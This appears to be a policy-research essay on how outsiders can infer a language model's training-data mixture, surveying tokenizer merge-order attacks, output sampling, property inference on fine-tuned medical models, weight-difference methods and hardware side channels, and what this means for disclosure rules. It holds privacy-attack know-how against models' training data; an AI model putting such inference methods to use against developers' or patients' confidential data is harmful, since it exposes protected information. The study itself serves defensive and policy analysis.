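Membership inference tests whether a particular document or dataset was in the training data. Extraction gets a model to reproduce training text word for word. Mixture inference estimates how much of the corpus each kind of data makes up, so it is the only one of the three that directly concerns the recipe.

A rival can't easily find a model's training data mixture by testing thousands of documents for membership and counting the hits. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tests make many mistakes, and more on some kinds of text than on others, so the mistakes don't cancel out. Extracted text is no better a guide, because the passages a model reproduces are usually a biased sample of what it learned from (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*).

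### What a tokenizer reveals

The best evidence on mixture inference comes from tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Companies often publish them even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Most developers build them with a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. The program splits a large sample of text into single bytes, which are roughly characters.
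2. It counts every neighbouring pair and merges the most common pair into a new token.
3. It recounts and repeats this tens of thousands of times, keeping a list of the merges in order.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed that the order of this list reveals the proportions of the sample. The 52nd merge in the tokenizer for GPT-4o, for example, joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in code and rare in prose. If αᵢ is the share of category i and cᵢ(p) is how often pair p occurs in that category at a given step, the pair m that the program merged must satisfy

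Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p)

for every other pair p. Suppose a sample contained only English prose and code, with these rates per 10,000 characters:

| Pair | English prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" then "h" | 300 | 100 |
| Semicolon then line break | 0 | 400 |
| Two spaces | 0 | 300 |

If α is the English share of the sample and the program merged the semicolon pair first, then 400(1 − α) is at least 300α + 100(1 − α), so α is at most 50%. If it merged "th" next, ahead of the two spaces, then 300α + 100(1 − α) is at least 300(1 − α), so α is at least 40%. Thousands of further merges narrow the range. Some inequalities will conflict because a rival has to count pairs in similar text rather than the original sample, so the method searches for the mixture that violates them least.

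Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points for mixtures of ten languages and about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of source (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), which share much more of their vocabulary. The error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points when the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia articles but the tokenizers had learned from web pages.

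They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers, which took up to a day of computing per tokenizer. They estimated that code made up 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5% for an early Claude tokenizer, and that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English.

These are estimates of the tokenizer's data, which may differ from the model's corpus. Llama 1 is a good test because Meta published the mix of its training data. The method estimated that 23.1% of the tokenizer's data was books and 11.3% was web pages, but Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web text from Common Crawl and C4. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different collection. Developers also reuse other companies' tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer takes its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so a rival who studied the whole merge list would mostly learn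 about OpenAI's data. The estimates for OpenAI's models may be closer to the models' actual training data, since OpenAI says it trained its tokenizers on the models' pretraining corpus, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025).

A tokenizer can also contain clues about data sources, which are among the most sensitive facts a developer holds. If a word used often on one site but rarely elsewhere has its own token, that site was probably in the tokenizer's training data. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) tested this on 4,133 websites, half of which had been used to train the tokenizer. With the largest vocabulary, the paper's method identified 37% of the included sites and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Removing rare tokens weakened such attacks but didn't stop them, and shuffling the merge order made little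 difference.

However, a rival needs a site's text to test the site, so this method can confirm a guess but can't find an archive the rival has never heard of. A wide search would also produce many false alarms. If a rival tested 10,000 sites and only 100 were in the data, it would correctly flag about 37 and wrongly flag about 99.

### What a model's own text reveals

A model that trained on a lot of code should tend to write a lot of code when nothing in the prompt steers it. Luo and colleagues had models write text in response to neutral prompts, sorted it with a classifier, and then corrected for the classifier's known errors, much as an auditor would when measuring hazardous text. They tested models whose recipes are public and scored each estimate by its overlap with the true mixture:

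overlap = 1 − ½ Σ |true share − estimated share|

With six broad categories, the overlap was 94% to 95% for three of four models and 79% for the fourth. The best membership test reached no more than 48% on any of the four. The overlap fell to 62% to 66% with 17 categories, and to 30% for a coding model with 87 programming languages.

The headline scores are less impressive than they look, because web text makes up most of these corpora. OLMo 2's data was 95.5% web text, so someone who guessed 100% would have scored 95.5%, while the method scored 89%. Its estimates for small categories were often far off:

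| Source | OLMo 1B, true | OLMo 1B, estimated | OLMo 3, true | OLMo 3, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 81.1% | 84.0% | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Code | 13.4% | 12.9% | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Books | 0.2% | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Academic papers | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.04% | 8.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.9% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

A rival would learn that both models were trained mostly on web text, which it would have assumed anyway, but it would badly misjudge how much academic writing was in their training data.

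The researchers also trained small models on data that was 5%, 10% or 20% toxic text, and estimated those shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates rank the models correctly, so they could help an analyst decide which model to test first. But errors of two or three percentage points are thousands of times larger than the 0.0006% of hazardous biology in the example disclosure form, so this method could not measure that figure.

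The method is also weaker for models that rivals can reach only through an interface, because companies almost always post-train those models. Luo and colleagues warn that extensive post-training can pull a model's output away from the original mixture. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes another approach, which combines the proportions in a model's output with the laws developers use to predict how a mixture affects loss. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024), which proposed this approach, gave only preliminary estimates because it lacked suitable mixing laws.

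### Facts about fine-tuning data

Property inference means learning an aggregate fact about training data by examining or querying the trained model. Huang, Yadav and colleagues tested it on models fine-tuned on doctor-patient conversations. They tried to recover the share of female patients, which they had set at 30%, 50% or 70%, and the shares of conversations about mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth.

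One attack needs only the ability to query the model. The attacker has the model write many conversations, labels them, and counts how many have the property. A stronger attack uses word frequencies, but the attacker must also know how the developer fine-tuned the model and on how much data, and must have similar data for training comparison models. The table gives the average errors for Llama 3, in percentage points. Some models learned to predict whole conversations, and others only the doctor's answers.

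| Property and attack | Trained on whole conversations | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Female patients, by querying | 0.6–1.3 | 5.8–23.6 |
| Female patients, by word frequency | 2.5–5.8 | 7.3–10.7 |
| Mental disorders (true share 5.1%), by querying | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Digestive disorders (12.7%), by querying | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Childbirth (10.6%), by querying | 4.6 | 7.7 |

The attacks work best when the model was trained to write the part of the conversation that contains the fact. Patients usually reveal their gender in the question, so a model trained only to write answers reveals much less. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points across the three gender shares, and simple querying did slightly worse on the answers-only models.

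Developers can also train a model to mislead an attacker. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), Huang, Yadav and colleagues used ordinary post-training methods to push the gender balance of a model's output towards 50%. For models trained on whole conversations, this raised the querying attack's error from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, with almost no loss in the quality of the medical answers. The word-frequency attack was harder to stop, and its error after the defence was 7 to 8 points. The paper notes that differential privacy gives limited protection against this kind of inference, which is consistent with its weakness in hiding a recipe.

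This defence would mislead safety analysts as well as rivals, and the researchers acknowledge that developers could use it to hide demographic bias in their data. An outsider who estimated the corpus's contents from a model's output would then get a wrong answer with no warning. Neither study tested a general-purpose chatbot, whose post-training data covers far more than one subject.

### What weights and hardware reveal

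Anyone with both the base and fine-tuned versions of an open-weight model can subtract one set of weights from the other to see how fine-tuning changed the model. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to search public text for documents that would have changed the base model in the same direction, then trains a new model on them.

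On a test of sorting news articles by subject, the new model got 80% right, compared with 65% for a model trained on random documents and 88% for one trained on the real data. The gaps were wider on a harder test with 14 categories, where the new model scored 60%, the model trained on random documents 40%, and the one trained on the real data 88%. The method can give a rival part of the benefit of having the secret dataset without identifying it.

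*WARP* (Tzu-Heng Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same two sets of weights to estimate a fine-tuning mixture. Its average error per category was 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2, two small and very old models, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. The method needs labelled samples from the same source as the secret data, which a rival trying to copy an unusual dataset would rarely have. Its best version also learned from other models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

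Both methods compare a model with its base version. Neither recovers a pretraining recipe, because that comparison would need the random weights from which pretraining started, and developers don't usually publish those.

Hardware activity can also give clues about a model's training data. *TRANSCOPE* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) recorded activity such as memory use and power while models ran on the researchers' own machines. Tokenizers tend to give common words low numbers, and a model stores its information about each token in numerical order. Text with common words therefore uses a compact region of memory, while text with unusual words uses locations spread across it. The method distinguished grant descriptions from company emails with 98% accuracy when one of the two matched the training data.

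This result shows only whether a text resembles the training data. The paper treats that as equivalent to membership, but a new article in a familiar style could easily look like an old one. In the grants and emails test, the researchers had also built the tokenizer from the matching collection, which makes the difference easier to detect. The method doesn't estimate a mixture, but it could still be useful for closed models that run on customers' own devices, since the customers control the hardware even though they can't read the weights.

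### What looks recoverable

The entries in the table below are judgements based on these experiments. "Open-weight" means that the developer has released the weights of both the base version and the finished chatbot, and "interface only" means that outsiders can query the finished chatbot but not inspect it.

| Fact | Open-weight model | Interface only |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of major languages and of code | Recoverable if the tokenizer's data matches the corpus | The same if the tokenizer is public, otherwise mostly hidden |
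| Shares of broad sources, such as web text and books | Partly recoverable | Mostly hidden |
| Shares of narrow topics, such as virology | Hidden | Hidden |
| Whether a named website was in the data | Partly recoverable | Partly recoverable if the tokenizer is public |
| Make-up of a narrow fine-tuning dataset | Partly recoverable | Partly recoverable |
| Make-up of a general chatbot's post-training data | Mostly hidden | Hidden |
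| Hazardous text left after filtering | Hidden | Hidden |
| Filter design and training schedule | Hidden | Hidden |

Publishing rounded language shares would therefore do little extra harm to a developer with a public tokenizer. If a rival can already estimate that the English share is within two points of 60%, disclosing "60%" only makes the rival somewhat more confident.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the amount of hazardous text in the training data, because no outside method comes close to measuring it. The argument for publishing that figure has to be that it has little value to competitors. Analysts can use every method that rivals can, so disclosure helps them most when it covers facts those methods can't uncover.

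### Whether a difficult inference leaves a secret

Developers can reply that a fact isn't "readily" ascertainable if finding it takes months of expert work and the answer may still be wrong. This is a good argument for most of the recipe. A company about to spend $100 million on training wouldn't want to rely on a mixture estimate that could be off by ten points, so a confirmed figure would be worth paying for. Publishing the figure would give it to every competitor at once, including those without the skill to infer it. It could also make other estimates more accurate, since a reconstruction attack can combine a published figure with an inferred one.

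The trade-secret argument against disclosure is weak for the mix of languages in a public tokenizer's training data, which a rival can estimate in a day on one computer with published code. The argument is also much stronger against disclosing exact figures than against disclosing ranges. Suppose a rival estimates that code makes up 17% of a corpus, give or take five points. An exact figure of 15% would save the rival some experiments, but it would learn nothing new from a range of 10% to 25%.

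An office that sets such ranges could first run the published attacks on each model, then make the ranges at least as wide as the uncertainty the attacks leave. It would then have evidence, independent of the developer's word, of what rivals can know. xAI's court filings describe how rivals would use its mixture, and a test like this could show how much of that mixture they can already estimate.

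This approach could backfire if developers were allowed more secrecy for releasing models that reveal less. They could stop publishing tokenizers, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, or withhold the base versions that analysts use to look for hidden bias. To avoid encouraging this, the office could set a minimum level of detail for every developer and use the tests only to decide whether to ask for more.
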